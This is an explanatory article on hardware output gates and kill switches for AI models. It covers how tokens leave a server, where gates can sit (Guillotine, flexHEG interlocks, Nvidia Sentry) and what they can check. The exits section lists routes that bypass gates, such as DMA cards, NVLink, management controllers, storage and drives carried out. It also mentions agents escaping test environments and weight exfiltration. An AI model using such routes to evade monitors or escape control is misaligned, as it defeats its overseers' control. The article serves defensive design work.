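# Hardware-level output gating and kill switches for AI systems: how they would work and why they are hard to build

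## How a model's output leaves the machine, and what could stop it

A large language model runs on ordinary, if expensive, computers. Its output, whether an answer, program code or a command to other software, starts as numbers in a chip's memory and affects nothing until other parts of the computer move it off the chip. An *output gate* lets a model's output leave the machine only after it passes a check. A *kill switch* stops a model's computation or disconnects the model, regardless of its output. Programmers can write both as ordinary software, but the hardware-level versions sit below the model and the application, in the *execution layer*, which is the hardware and lowest-level software that run the model and move its data. Most complete designs are still research papers, theses or vendors' reference designs, though many of their components are standard equipment in data centres.

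### The path of a token

A model runs on two kinds of hardware. The *accelerator*, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does most of the arithmetic. The *host*, an ordinary computer with its own CPU and memory, sends data to the accelerator and collects the results. CPUs also manage a model's access to outside services and input/output devices, according to *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which describes a sandbox design for dangerous models.

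Serving programs differ in detail. One of them, vLLM, is easy to follow because it is open source and engineers have written walk-throughs of it, including *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) and *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)* (Yucesoy and Li, 2025).

Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of France is". The accelerator passes it through the model's layers as *tokens*, the units of text a language model reads and produces, each of which the machine stores as a number. The last layer yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a sampling step turns the scores into a choice. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

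$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how often the choice departs from the top score. Gordic's example sets $T$ to 0.8 and samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The outcome is one integer (with luck, the number for "Paris"), and it is still in the accelerator's memory.

The integer crosses to the host by *direct memory access* (DMA), in which a device copies data to or from memory without the CPU executing an instruction for each piece. The CPU requests the copy, and a dedicated copy engine on the GPU carries it out. According to teaching slides from Purdue University on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, the host memory must be "pinned", which means that the operating system may not page it out. If a program uses ordinary memory instead, the transfer needs an extra copy through a pinned buffer. Each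 token therefore lands in physical memory that stays in place during the copy, which makes that memory easier to guard.

Software handles the next steps. vLLM's engine puts the integer in a queue, and a background loop passes it to another process, which looks up the matching text. A server process then sends the text to the client, in small chunks as the tokens arrive or in one piece when the answer is complete. The operating system hands the resulting packets to the network card, which typically fetches them from host memory by its own DMA transfer.

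Serving a model involves many processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* lists six for a typical machine with four GPUs (one server, one engine and four workers) and 17 for an eight-GPU deployment that runs four copies of the model. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* and the documentation of Mini-SGLang, a smaller open-source system, describe a similar division between a user-facing server and the processes that drive the GPUs. The large AI companies keep their serving code private, so outsiders can only infer how closely they follow this layout.

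Interrupting this route is harder in current serving systems because a single copy to the host rarely holds just one user's token. vLLM advances many requests in each step. With speculative decoding, where a method that needs little compute guesses $k$ tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, a request can gain up to $k+1$ tokens at once. The host therefore receives a small table of integers from unrelated conversations, and it keeps the list that matches rows to requests.

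The other is that the accelerator no longer waits for the host to receive a token before it goes on. A model needs its last token to compute the next one, and newer software keeps that token on the accelerator while making a separate copy for the host. On AWS's own AI chips, the chosen token feeds straight into the next step while a separate thread delivers it to the CPU. vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* sets a goal of never making GPU work synchronise with the CPU. The speed gains can be modest. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* reports that, in the developers' own benchmark, removing the remaining waits under speculative decoding cut the average time per token by 6.3% on four GPUs. A gate that blocks the host's copy does not by itself stop the computation, because the next step may already be running.

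### Tool calls take the same route

A tool call is a model's request that a program do something, such as search the web, run a command or send an email. The model generates the request as tokens, like any other output. To delete a file, for example, it generates a short string, perhaps the name of a delete function followed by the file's path. Serving software such as vLLM includes parsers that extract these strings from the generated text and pass them on in a structured form. The file is not deleted until another program reads the request and executes it. That program then feeds the result back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats.

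Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that the model is like an actor and the harness is like the stage and the script. A harness can be as small as 20 or 30 lines of code, and if one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can connect to another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems right for a harness that has already spread across computers with no common owner, but too pessimistic for the more usual case, where an operator runs the model and the harness on servers it controls and can stop both.

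Tool calls are made of tokens, so an output gate needs no separate channel for them, but it must sit between the model and whatever executes the call. If the harness runs on the same host as the model, a command can alter the local disk before any packet reaches the network card, so a gate there would act too late.

### Hardware that can intercept the traffic

An *IOMMU* is a hardware unit that controls which memory addresses a device can reach by DMA. The operating system, or a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine), lists the permitted addresses in the unit's tables, and the unit rejects transfers to any others. A *DPU*, or data processing unit, is a network card with its own processors and memory, separate from the host's. Software on the card can keep inspecting packets after an intruder takes over the host, provided the host cannot control the card.

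A *trap* forces running code to hand control to a privileged handler when a defined event occurs, such as a program trying to write to memory it isn't allowed to access. CPU traps respond to the actions of the CPU's own instructions. The accelerator copies data without a CPU instruction for each piece, so a trap on the host's memory accesses misses the copy, and the IOMMU has to control it instead.

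Any of these parts can break, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens when one does. A gate that breaks or loses contact can either block output (*fail closed*) or let it through unchecked (*fail open*). If it fails closed, each fault causes an outage for every customer behind the gate. If it fails open, an attacker can break the gate first and then send the data.

### Three mechanisms that share a name

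Public debate seldom separates these mechanisms. USA Today describes "kill switch" as a catch-all for any software or hardware guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by AI agents, and members of Congress have used the phrase in bills. It covers at least three devices. An output gate blocks one output and leaves the model running. A kill switch in the strict sense ends or disconnects the computation. A *chip licence lock* lets a chip work only while it holds a valid licence, so a smuggled or stolen chip becomes useless.

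Output gates, kill switches and licence locks work in different situations. If an agent on a properly licensed company's servers produces a command to wipe a customer's database, an output gate that recognises the command can block it without interrupting the other conversations on the machine. A kill switch also stops the command, but it ends those conversations too. The licence lock has no effect because the company's licence is valid. If the agent has found a route out of the machine that the gate does not cover, the gate is useless, but the kill switch still works if somebody notices in time. If thieves have moved the chips to their own data centre, the licence lock may be the only one of the three that they do not control.

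Shutting down a data centre is also a much harder decision than withholding one command at an output gate. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that a shutdown halts everything running in the data centre and exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argued that if the people in charge of the switch are not liable for the harm they fail to prevent, it may not be rational for them ever to use it.

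Some proposals fit none of the three exactly. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that a GPU load a model only if it has a safety certificate, much as a browser checks a website's certificate before treating the connection as secure. This would license models rather than owners. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe, and suggests checking instead that the model is the developer's unmodified original. The check happens only when the model loads, so it does not restrict what an approved model later produces.

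### A yardstick from 1972

Computer security has had a standard for mechanisms of this kind since 1972, when a panel of specialists studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's recommended approach, which is based on a *reference monitor* that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson requires that the mechanism performing this check always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

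Put a model in the place of the malicious user, or an intruder who controls the software around the model, and the requirements carry over to an output gate almost unchanged. (For a kill switch "always invoked" needs a different reading, since the switch acts on demand: it must work every time somebody uses it.)

Anderson reasons that if the check is not "always invoked" for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. Today they would be called part of the *trusted computing base*, all the parts that must work correctly for the gate to hold. Model servers have many routes around a gate that checks only tokens, because accelerators also send out other data. In one setup Gordic describes, a group of machines processes the prompts and writes the intermediate results to a shared store, and a second group reads them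 and generates the text. Models too large for one machine pass partial results over the network at every step. The gate must cover these routes too, or everything with access to them must be trustworthy.

Anderson's worked example of failure also centres on input and output. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write anything outside that area, the program called the supervisor, the core of the operating system. Most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not serve as the reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Nor did the system resist tampering; Anderson notes that several penetration exercises against it had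 succeeded. A GPU server has much the same design, but the driver and operating system that control its input and output are far larger.

Anderson argues that the mechanism must be small because confidence in its security has to come from examining all of it, which is feasible only if there is not much of it. Hiring experts to attack the system is no substitute, because they can only reveal flaws. If they fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown. Anderson also sees little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, and today's serving software was developed for speed, without a gate in mind.

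Unlike Anderson's monitor, which looks up in a table whether a user may read a file, an output gate may have to judge what a text means. The component that does this will often be another neural network, which nobody can verify in Anderson's sense. Mickens and colleagues treat their misbehaviour detector as a black box and still count it in the trusted computing base. A designer can keep the part that blocks small and let a larger component do the judging, but this guarantees only that nothing leaves without a verdict, and the verdict may be wrong.

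Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works. Designers of a gate cannot assume all of this in a data centre, where there are many technicians and spare cables.

### Why go below software, and what it costs

The argument for the execution layer is that a safeguard running beside the model can be compromised through the software they share. For example, vLLM's guided decoding can already forbid individual tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, so that sampling never picks them. But an intruder who takes over the worker process can skip this step, and one who takes over the host's operating system can read tokens out of the pinned buffer and send them by another route. The intruder might be an outsider, a dishonest employee, or the model itself, if it generates commands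 that exploit a flaw in the host. A gate that has its own processor and memory and accepts no commands from the host can keep blocking output even after the host is compromised.

A gate at a lower level of the system has less information about what the output means. When the accelerator copies out its results, the data are only integers representing text, a few at a time and from many conversations. By the time the text reaches the network card, it has normally been encrypted for the client, so the card handles unreadable bytes unless the operator moves the encryption onto the card. A program in the harness, by contrast, has access to the complete command, the identity of the user who requested it and the file it would delete. Designers can give a low-level gate some of this context, for example by having it convert the integers to text and sort them by conversation, but each addition makes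 the gate larger and harder to verify.

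## Where to put the gate

A gate stops only the data that passes through it, so a builder must first list every route out of the machine. Tokens usually travel from the accelerator to host memory and then to the network card. An AI server has several other routes, and engineers added many of them so that the host's CPU would not slow data transfers.

### The inventory of exits

Devices other than the host can also read an accelerator's memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia supports direct memory access (DMA) to its GPUs' main memory by other companies' devices, so a card in a spare slot could fetch data without the host's CPU handling any of it. Each tray of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs, has eight slots for storage drives on PCIe (the standard connection between a host and its add-on cards), and operators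 may leave some of them empty. Petrie and Aarne have a monitoring device in mind for an empty slot, but an intruder's card would work there too.

Network cards have the same access. A card can read the accelerator's memory by DMA and send the data straight to another machine, at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second on the cards Petrie and Aarne describe. A gate that guards only the pinned buffer in host memory misses this traffic. Large installations also have two networks. In describing its BlueField Astra management system, Nvidia distinguishes a front-end network, which connects users and applications to the cluster, from a back-end network, which connects the GPUs to one another. If a builder gates only the front end, data can bypass the gate through any back-end machine that has its own way out.

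Accelerators in the same server or rack usually also have direct links. Nvidia's version, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 GPU without going through a network card. Data can move over it from a GPU whose host has a gate to one whose host has none, although NVLink by itself does not lead out of the building.

Storage works like a slow network link, because a second machine can later read what the first one wrote. Serving systems write more than finished answers. Some also save the intermediate results of long conversations, for which Nvidia now offers a dedicated "context memory" system with its own processor. Before the current generation of this hardware, according to the systems integrator WWT, the platforms that companies rely on for AI could not enforce rules on the storage path itself. A gate on that path also has to handle each storage protocol separately. Lockwood,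 in *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, gives an example. The storage company MinIO says it will use Nvidia's DOCA Vault to enforce security on S3, a common protocol for storing data in the cloud, but Vault works only with file systems and does not support S3. (Lockwood helped to design another vendor's use of the same hardware.)

The parts that manage the server are easier to forget. Most servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets operators switch the machine on, update it and read its sensors even when the main operating system is down. It often has its own network port. Petrie and Aarne describe a newer plug-in version that connects over PCIe and might be able to read GPU memory. The GPU has management processors too. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small cores on each chip, and some of them make up a system processor with access to everything in the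 GPU, including the memory controllers. Someone who controls the firmware on these parts may be able to get tokens out without using their usual route.

Debug ports are connectors or contacts through which an engineer can halt a chip and read its memory. They are useful during development but dangerous once the server is in service, so a builder would want to disable them before then. Most can only be used with physical access, so protecting them takes locks and inspections as well as electronics.

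People and radio waves can also carry data out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers a small computing cluster that two rival states would both have to trust. It suggests checking staff for storage devices as they leave and, if necessary, enclosing the room in a metal cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. An ordinary company would probably find the cage excessive, but the exit checks seem more reasonable, since a drive can hold a copy of a model.

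The builder can gate each exit, remove it, or add everything that can use it to the trusted computing base. The builder also needs to update the list of exits regularly. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to look for new hardware as well as damage, because a model might persuade a technician to install something.

### Five positions compared

The table compares five places for a gate. The entries assume that the gate itself works and that the builder has added no others.

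| Position | Data that reaches it | What it can stop | What goes round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the accelerator | Token scores, tokens and intermediate results, before any copy leaves the chip | Any copy out of the chip, and the computation itself | Data that flawed or malicious firmware on the same chip sends out; work on chips without a gate |
| At the accelerator's network interface | Traffic between machines; accelerator memory too, if the card reads it by DMA | Transfers to other machines, especially unapproved ones | Copies to the host and its local disks; direct links such as NVLink |
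| On separate CPU cores | Every request from the model's software to a device | Device requests, and the part of the model's software that runs on the CPU | Transfers that a GPU starts by itself, unless the gate has closed those routes beforehand |
| On a DPU | All traffic that the operator routes through the card, in readable form if the card decrypts it | Messages between a model and its harness; network connections; some file access | Actions on the local host after a message has passed; NVLink; network traffic on other cards |
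| At the building's network edge | Packets that leave the site, normally encrypted | Connections to chosen destinations; unusually large transfers | Everything inside the building, including commands to internal systems; private lines; drives that people carry out |

A gate inside the accelerator gets the most complete data, but Baker and colleagues explain why it may be the hardest to trust. They compare security features built into AI chips with separate devices attached to them, as ways to verify international agreements, but the reasoning applies to gates too. If the same chip runs the model and gates its output, better security can mean lower performance or a later release, and chip companies have commercial reasons to avoid both. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, close to one estimate of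 Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

A separate device can have a simpler design and a different manufacturer, and operators can attach some versions to chips they already own. But it has to infer from the outside what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which would log a random sample of the data passing between chips for later analysis. A tap copies data that continues to its destination, so it can reveal a violation afterwards but cannot prevent one. A gate has to sit in the data's path to hold it back, so the gate's own faults and delays hold up everything behind it.

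### Cheap at the edge, expensive between chips

The cost of a gate depends largely on how much traffic passes through its position. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a server with eight GPUs generates 20,000 tokens a second for all its users, and each token takes four bytes. The model's entire output is 80 kilobytes a second. Labels and packet headers might multiply that by fifty, to 4 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office computer could process. NVLink can carry 900 gigabytes a second on a single H100, about eleven million times the volume of the tokens alone.

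Petrie and Aarne estimate what it would cost just to encrypt such traffic. They count about 75 operations per byte, 50 for the standard cipher AES-256 and 25 for a code that lets the recipient detect changes. An H100 can perform $1.98\times10^{15}$ simple integer operations a second, so encrypting everything on its NVLink connections would need

$$\frac{900\times10^{9}\times 75}{1.98\times10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

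of the chip's capacity. For the PCIe connection, at 128 gigabytes a second, the share is about 0.5%. (Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result is right.) For the traffic between the chip and its own memory, about 3 terabytes a second, it is 11%. The tokens in the example would need about three billionths.

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits would do better than the GPU's general arithmetic units. With AES-GCM, the encryption mode Petrie and Aarne discuss, the hardware can also compute a stream of key material before the data arrives and then combine the two in a single quick step. Encryption therefore need not add much delay, but it still needs circuits fast enough to keep up with the data.

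Encryption treats all bytes alike, but judging what the data means is much harder on the internal links than at the edge, where a gate with the right keys can read text. The data passing between accelerators consists of partial results, long lists of numbers that make sense only with the rest of the computation. Petrie and Aarne observe that each accelerator, taken in isolation, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A gate on these links can hardly check for dangerous commands, though it can control which chips receive the data.

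A gate at the network edge is cheap only if little besides the model's answers leaves the building. Data centres also send out logs, backups and copies of models, each of which can carry far more data than the answers do. To keep the gate cheap, an operator has to give this traffic a separate, tightly controlled exit or stop it altogether. A gate at the edge also can't stop many tool calls, because they take effect inside the site. For example, an agent can delete a database in the next room without sending any packets off site.

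### Guillotine: a gate with its own processor cores

Guillotine, which Mickens and colleagues described in a 2025 operating systems workshop paper, moves the gate onto CPU cores that never run the model's software.

An ordinary hypervisor takes turns with the programs it confines on the same processor cores, and both leave traces in the same caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. A confined program can sometimes time its own memory accesses to work out what the hypervisor has been doing. Guillotine reserves some cores, called *model cores*, for the model's software and others, called *hypervisor cores*, for the gate. Each group has its own memory and caches, and no wiring leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory.

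Control runs in one direction. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect and change its registers and memory while it is halted, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also lock the model core's memory settings so that the model cannot create new executable code. (Guillotine adds graded levels of isolation and a vote among administrators to move between them.)

Suppose the model's software needs to send a message over the network. The model core has no direct access to the network card, so it writes a request into memory it shares with the hypervisor cores. It then raises an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core examine the request. If the request appears reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself, writes the result into the shared memory, and interrupts the model core. A hardware limit on the rate of interrupts prevents a hostile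 model from overwhelming the hypervisor cores with requests.

The hypervisor grants access to devices through *ports*. Each port lets a model core use one device and corresponds to one address in the shared memory. Without a port for the disk, the model's software has no address to write to in order to reach it. Cloud companies often give programs direct access to part of a network card, using a standard called SR-IOV, because it is faster. Mickens and colleagues forbid this because it would bypass the hypervisor.

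On the CPU side, the design comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. It also helps keep the mechanism small, as he required. Because the model cores cannot reach anything sensitive, the hypervisor does not have to intercept and imitate privileged instructions as ordinary hypervisors do. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove the remaining code correct mathematically, and cite seL4, a small operating-system kernel with such a proof, as a precedent.

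The GPU is more awkward because most of the model's computation takes place there, yet Guillotine treats it as one more device behind a port. Mickens and colleagues report no implementation or measured overhead, and say only that Guillotine would increase the cost of operating a model.

How much the gate slows the system depends on how much the serving software batches its requests and how much the gate examines. To advance every conversation by one token, the software sends the GPU a series of small programs called kernels. As a rough example, assume that this step takes 20 milliseconds and needs 500 kernels, and that the gate spends 5 microseconds on each, enough for two interrupts and a brief check. If the GPU waits every time, the step takes 2.5 milliseconds longer, a slowdown of 12.5%. The software can also record the whole series once and replay it with a single request, in which case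 the gate adds only 5 microseconds to the step, or 0.025%. The actual slowdown could be anywhere between these figures or above them.

It is harder to decide how much the hypervisor core should examine. It could quickly confirm that a kernel is on an approved list, which may be enough for a service that runs the same model every day. Working out what an unfamiliar kernel does would take far longer. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to monitor every exchange between the model and a device synchronously, while the exchange is taking place, so it could not put off the difficult cases.

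A kernel that has started can also move data without further involvement from the CPU. On suitable hardware, it can write to another GPU over NVLink or start a transfer on a network card. Mickens and colleagues do not discuss this case. The hypervisor could limit such transfers when it sets up the GPU's memory, by giving the GPU access only to the outside addresses the job needs. This check would happen rarely and add little overhead, but it relies on the GPU to enforce its own memory tables, so Nvidia's proprietary chip would become part of the trusted computing base.

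Guillotine also has trouble with models that span several machines. Each hypervisor identifies itself with a digital certificate and rejects connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that models cannot cooperate to improve one another. Taken literally, this rule would stop a large model from exchanging partial results between two machines that each have a hypervisor. Either one hypervisor has to govern the whole group, or the rule needs an exception for machines that serve the same model, and someone would have to guard that exception against misuse.

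### The flexHEG interlock: a gate in the accelerator's data path

Petrie and Aarne put the gate at the accelerator, where Guillotine is weakest. Their *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would let a company prove how it has used its chips without disclosing its models. For example, the company could show that a training run stayed below an agreed size. A small *guarantee processor* would check that the rules were followed, and a secure enclosure would protect it from physical tampering.

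Some versions of the guarantee processor only take measurements. The version most relevant to an output gate, which Petrie and Aarne call an *interlock*, sits in the path that data and instructions take to and from the accelerator. It reads the traffic from a buffer and can hold it back. The accelerator can remain a black box, so the interlock requires less trust in the accelerator's internal workings and would be easier to adapt to chips from different companies.

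An interlock could be a circuit on the accelerator chip, a small chip next to it, part of the accelerator's memory, or a separate device on the network. The closer it is to the accelerator, the more data it must handle and the less delay it can add.

Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for a version that operators could add to existing machines. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and operators can replace them. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary in its cloud, and also fits other cards to its NVL72 racks. A network card can also read accelerator memory by DMA, so it need not rely entirely on the data that passes through it. The main obstacle is that the largest cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption, which would be costly to replace.

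The interlock would control the links between accelerators with keys. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and makes a list of the recipients it needs.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that can approve or refuse the connection, or from a local table.
4. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient, and sends the copies.
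5. The recipients decrypt the key and can, if the rules require it, check that the sender has approval too.
6. From then on, the sender's hardware encrypts all its outgoing data with the session key.

An intruder who diverts the traffic gets unreadable data. This is the most practical kind of gate for links whose contents nobody can interpret, because it controls who can read the data and doesn't depend on what the data means. However, each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, so an attacker who compromises one recipient's guarantee processor can read, and perhaps forge, data from every sender connected to that recipient. Network switches that do arithmetic on the data they carry would also have to join the scheme and decrypt the data first, which puts them inside the trusted computing base.

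Petrie and Aarne describe the interlock as the only path into the accelerator. When the interlock is a network card, this is true only if the builder closes or encloses the other paths. A GPU can still copy tokens to the host over PCIe, and the host can write them to a local disk. NVLink traffic also bypasses the card. One solution is to put a whole tray or rack in one enclosure, with an interlock wherever a cable leaves it. The gate then controls what leaves the enclosure, but it does not stop a tool call that the harness carries out inside it.

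Petrie and Aarne divide the hardware into *integrated* designs, which the manufacturer builds into the accelerator or its circuit board, and *retrofitted* ones, which somebody adds later. Integrated hardware gets better data and is harder to remove, but it takes a long time to arrive. They guess that adding it to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years (Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules). After that, drawing on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for developing the most advanced models. Adding these gives their range:

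$$(1\ \text{to}\ 4) + (2.7\ \text{to}\ 3.9) = 3.7\ \text{to}\ 7.9\ \text{years}$$

If a manufacturer started work in October 2026, gated chips would displace ungated chips between the middle of 2030 and the second half of 2034. If growth in computing power slowed, the older chips would stay useful for longer.

Even this range is probably optimistic for an output gate, because it describes frontier development, where companies want the newest hardware. A chip too slow to train a leading model can still run one, so ungated chips could produce output for years after the estimated date.

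Retrofitting would be quicker, and Petrie and Aarne prefer it partly because they wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. But an attacker may find it easier to separate a retrofitted device from the accelerator, and more people handle the chip before the device is attached. A device in a PCIe slot may also receive forged data if an attacker controls the components in between. Nvidia's "confidential computing" mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's owner, currently blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory, so Nvidia might have to change it. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention avoids these difficulties by measuring the chip's power use from outside, so it provides little evidence about whether an interlock would work.

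They also give rough limits on the cost increases buyers would tolerate: 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level support. If the share of the chip's capacity used for encryption translates roughly into cost, encrypting PCIe traffic fits within the normal limit, while encrypting NVLink traffic, at 3%, would need a regulation requiring it.

### Nvidia Sentry: a gate between the agent and the model

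Sentry is much closer to something a company can install. Nvidia introduced it in September 2026 as part of a platform for controlling AI agents, after reports of agents escaping from test environments. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* says Sentry needs supported hardware and is part of a reference design, a blueprint with recommended parts that other companies use to build their own systems.

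In October, Nvidia published a fuller design, the OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), the model runs on Rubin GPUs, the agents' software (the harness) runs on separate computers with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, and Sentry runs on BlueField-4 DPUs.

The architecture has two layers of control. OpenShell, the open-source software layer, runs each agent in an isolated environment on the CPU. According to Nvidia, it denies access by default and grants only the permissions that a declared task needs. OpenShell applies its rules outside the agent's process, so a model cannot change them through its output. But an agent that breaks out of OpenShell and takes over the host could change them. Sentry, the second layer, is meant for that case because it runs on the DPU, which does not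 depend on the host's software.

In Nvidia's (2026) technical account of Sentry, the DPU sits on the agent machine's only path to the model. When the harness sends a request, the DPU passes it to DOCA Tower, a proxy (a program that relays messages between two others). Tower ends the encrypted connection on the card so it can read the request, then checks the request against the operator's rules using Open Policy Agent, an open-source rules engine. Tower also inspects the model's replies.

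A second component, DOCA Argus, reads the host's memory from the DPU. Nvidia says Sentry's rules can use this information, for example to check whether the agent's software matches an approved version. This gives a gate on a network card some of the context it would otherwise lack. Specialised AI models can also classify the agent's messages, either before Tower forwards them or in parallel.

The position suits tool calls well. In Nvidia's design the model and the harness run on different machines, so each tool call has to cross the DPU before the harness can execute it. If the call matches a rule that forbids it, the DPU blocks it and the harness never receives it. If the DPU passes the call and the resulting action stays on the local machine, the DPU can no longer block it, so OpenShell has to. Argus may detect the damage, but Nvidia describes it as a source of telemetry and visibility,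 which means that other components have to do the blocking.

Nvidia describes the enforcement as "in silicon". That is accurate if it means that the rules run on separate hardware, which an intruder on the host cannot simply switch off. But the rules are still software, and the operators who write them can make mistakes. Tower is based on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy for general network traffic that is far larger than the mechanism Anderson had in mind. Tower also has to process messages from the agents it guards against, so a flaw in how Envoy parses them could give an agent a way into the DPU.

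Decrypting and inspecting everything takes computing power, and a DPU does not have much. The software company Tetrate tested Envoy on the older BlueField-3, which has 16 processor cores. In Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField-3*, a version that moved the cipher work to the card's network hardware handled about twice as much traffic as one that did all the encryption on the cores. This implies encryption can use about half of a proxy's capacity on such a card. Tetrate had an interest in the result, and the test did not involve Sentry's rules or classifiers.

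The best-known figure for Sentry is that it can quarantine an agent "within milliseconds" once the agent tries to leave its software boundary. That is fast compared with a human operator, but a network card running at 800 gigabits a second can move 100 megabytes in one millisecond. The delay matters when Sentry detects a problem through memory inspection or a classifier running in parallel, because the agent keeps working until the quarantine takes effect. It hardly matters for traffic that has to wait for Tower's verdict, since none of that traffic leaves in the meantime.

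Nvidia also claims that Sentry on BlueField-4 lets a system run up to 20% more agents, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026). Moving security work off the host's CPU could plausibly free some capacity. Both numbers come from Nvidia, and none of the press reports cited here mention an independent test. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour, and that this depends on how operators configure the rules and whether the monitoring recognises problems.

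Tower is an output gate, and the quarantine acts as a kill switch for one agent, while the model on the GPUs keeps running and serving other agents. Some headlines overstate this, though the text of Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* explains that Sentry is a safety net for boundaries set in advance, not a universal off switch.

Back-end network traffic does not go through the DPU, so with BlueField Astra the DPU programs the separate network cards that connect the GPUs, and those cards enforce the rules in hardware. Host software used to configure such cards, but in this design it cannot access their settings, so an intruder on the host cannot open a connection that the DPU has forbidden. Astra controls which machines can exchange data, much as the flexHEG interlock would, but it does not read the data as Tower does, and it does not cover NVLink.

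Only new equipment has all these parts. Nvidia says every computing and storage system in its Vera Rubin generation contains a BlueField-4. OpenShell can also run on Arm and Intel processors, but a company that installs it on older servers without the supported DPU gets only the software layer.

Hardwareluxx also points out that Nvidia supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A single supplier can integrate the parts closely, which is how the DPU came to control the GPUs' network cards. But a flaw in Nvidia's design methods, or an intruder in its firmware development, could affect both at once. Petrie and Aarne propose buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and following the majority when the processors disagree. They concede that each extra supplier is another company whose compromised part might sabotage the chip.

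## What the gate can check

A gate also needs a rule for which output to release. Some rules only require comparing numbers, which a simple circuit can do without error. Others depend on what a text means, which no machine can judge reliably. The table lists the checks roughly from most to least exact.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What the builder must trust besides the gate itself |
|---|---|---|
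| Signature or licence | A particular party approved this output, or this machine has permission to run | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Destination, format and size | The output has a permitted form and is going to a permitted place | Whoever wrote the list of permissions |
| Total volume | No more than a set amount of data has left | Nothing more, if every exit has a meter |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | The stated model very probably produced them | A second copy of the model, the logs and the random selection |
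| Machine-checked proof | The output has one precisely defined property | Whoever defined the property |
| Classifier | The content is probably harmless | Another model, its training data and its threshold |

### Signatures, destinations and formats

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and verification fails if even one character of the message changes. A gate can therefore confirm that a reviewer, human or machine, approved exactly this output. The gate's circuit can be small enough to test thoroughly, but it can't check whether the reviewer judged the output well. A licence check uses the same mathematics to confirm that a chip is allowed to run.

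Comparing an address with a list and counting the bytes in a message are simple checks. Checking the format takes a little more work. If a customer-service agent only needs to look up orders, the gate could accept one function name followed by an eight-digit order number and reject everything else. This would block a command to delete the database, even if an attacker had persuaded the model to write one. It would also leave little room for hidden data, because eight digits can carry at most $\log_2 10^8 \approx 27$ bits, while a 500-token free-text answer from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens could carry up to 8,500 bits.

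Format checks suit agents with narrow jobs, but not chatbots or coding assistants, whose output nobody can specify in advance. Even for a narrow job, somebody has to write the list of permitted commands, and a permitted command can still delete the wrong file.

### Limiting the total volume

A model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, are an obvious target for thieves, and they are far larger than most secrets. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a defence based on their size. A gate that only counts outgoing bytes can keep the total sent over the model's lifetime below the size of the weights, so an intruder who controls every server still cannot send out the complete weights.

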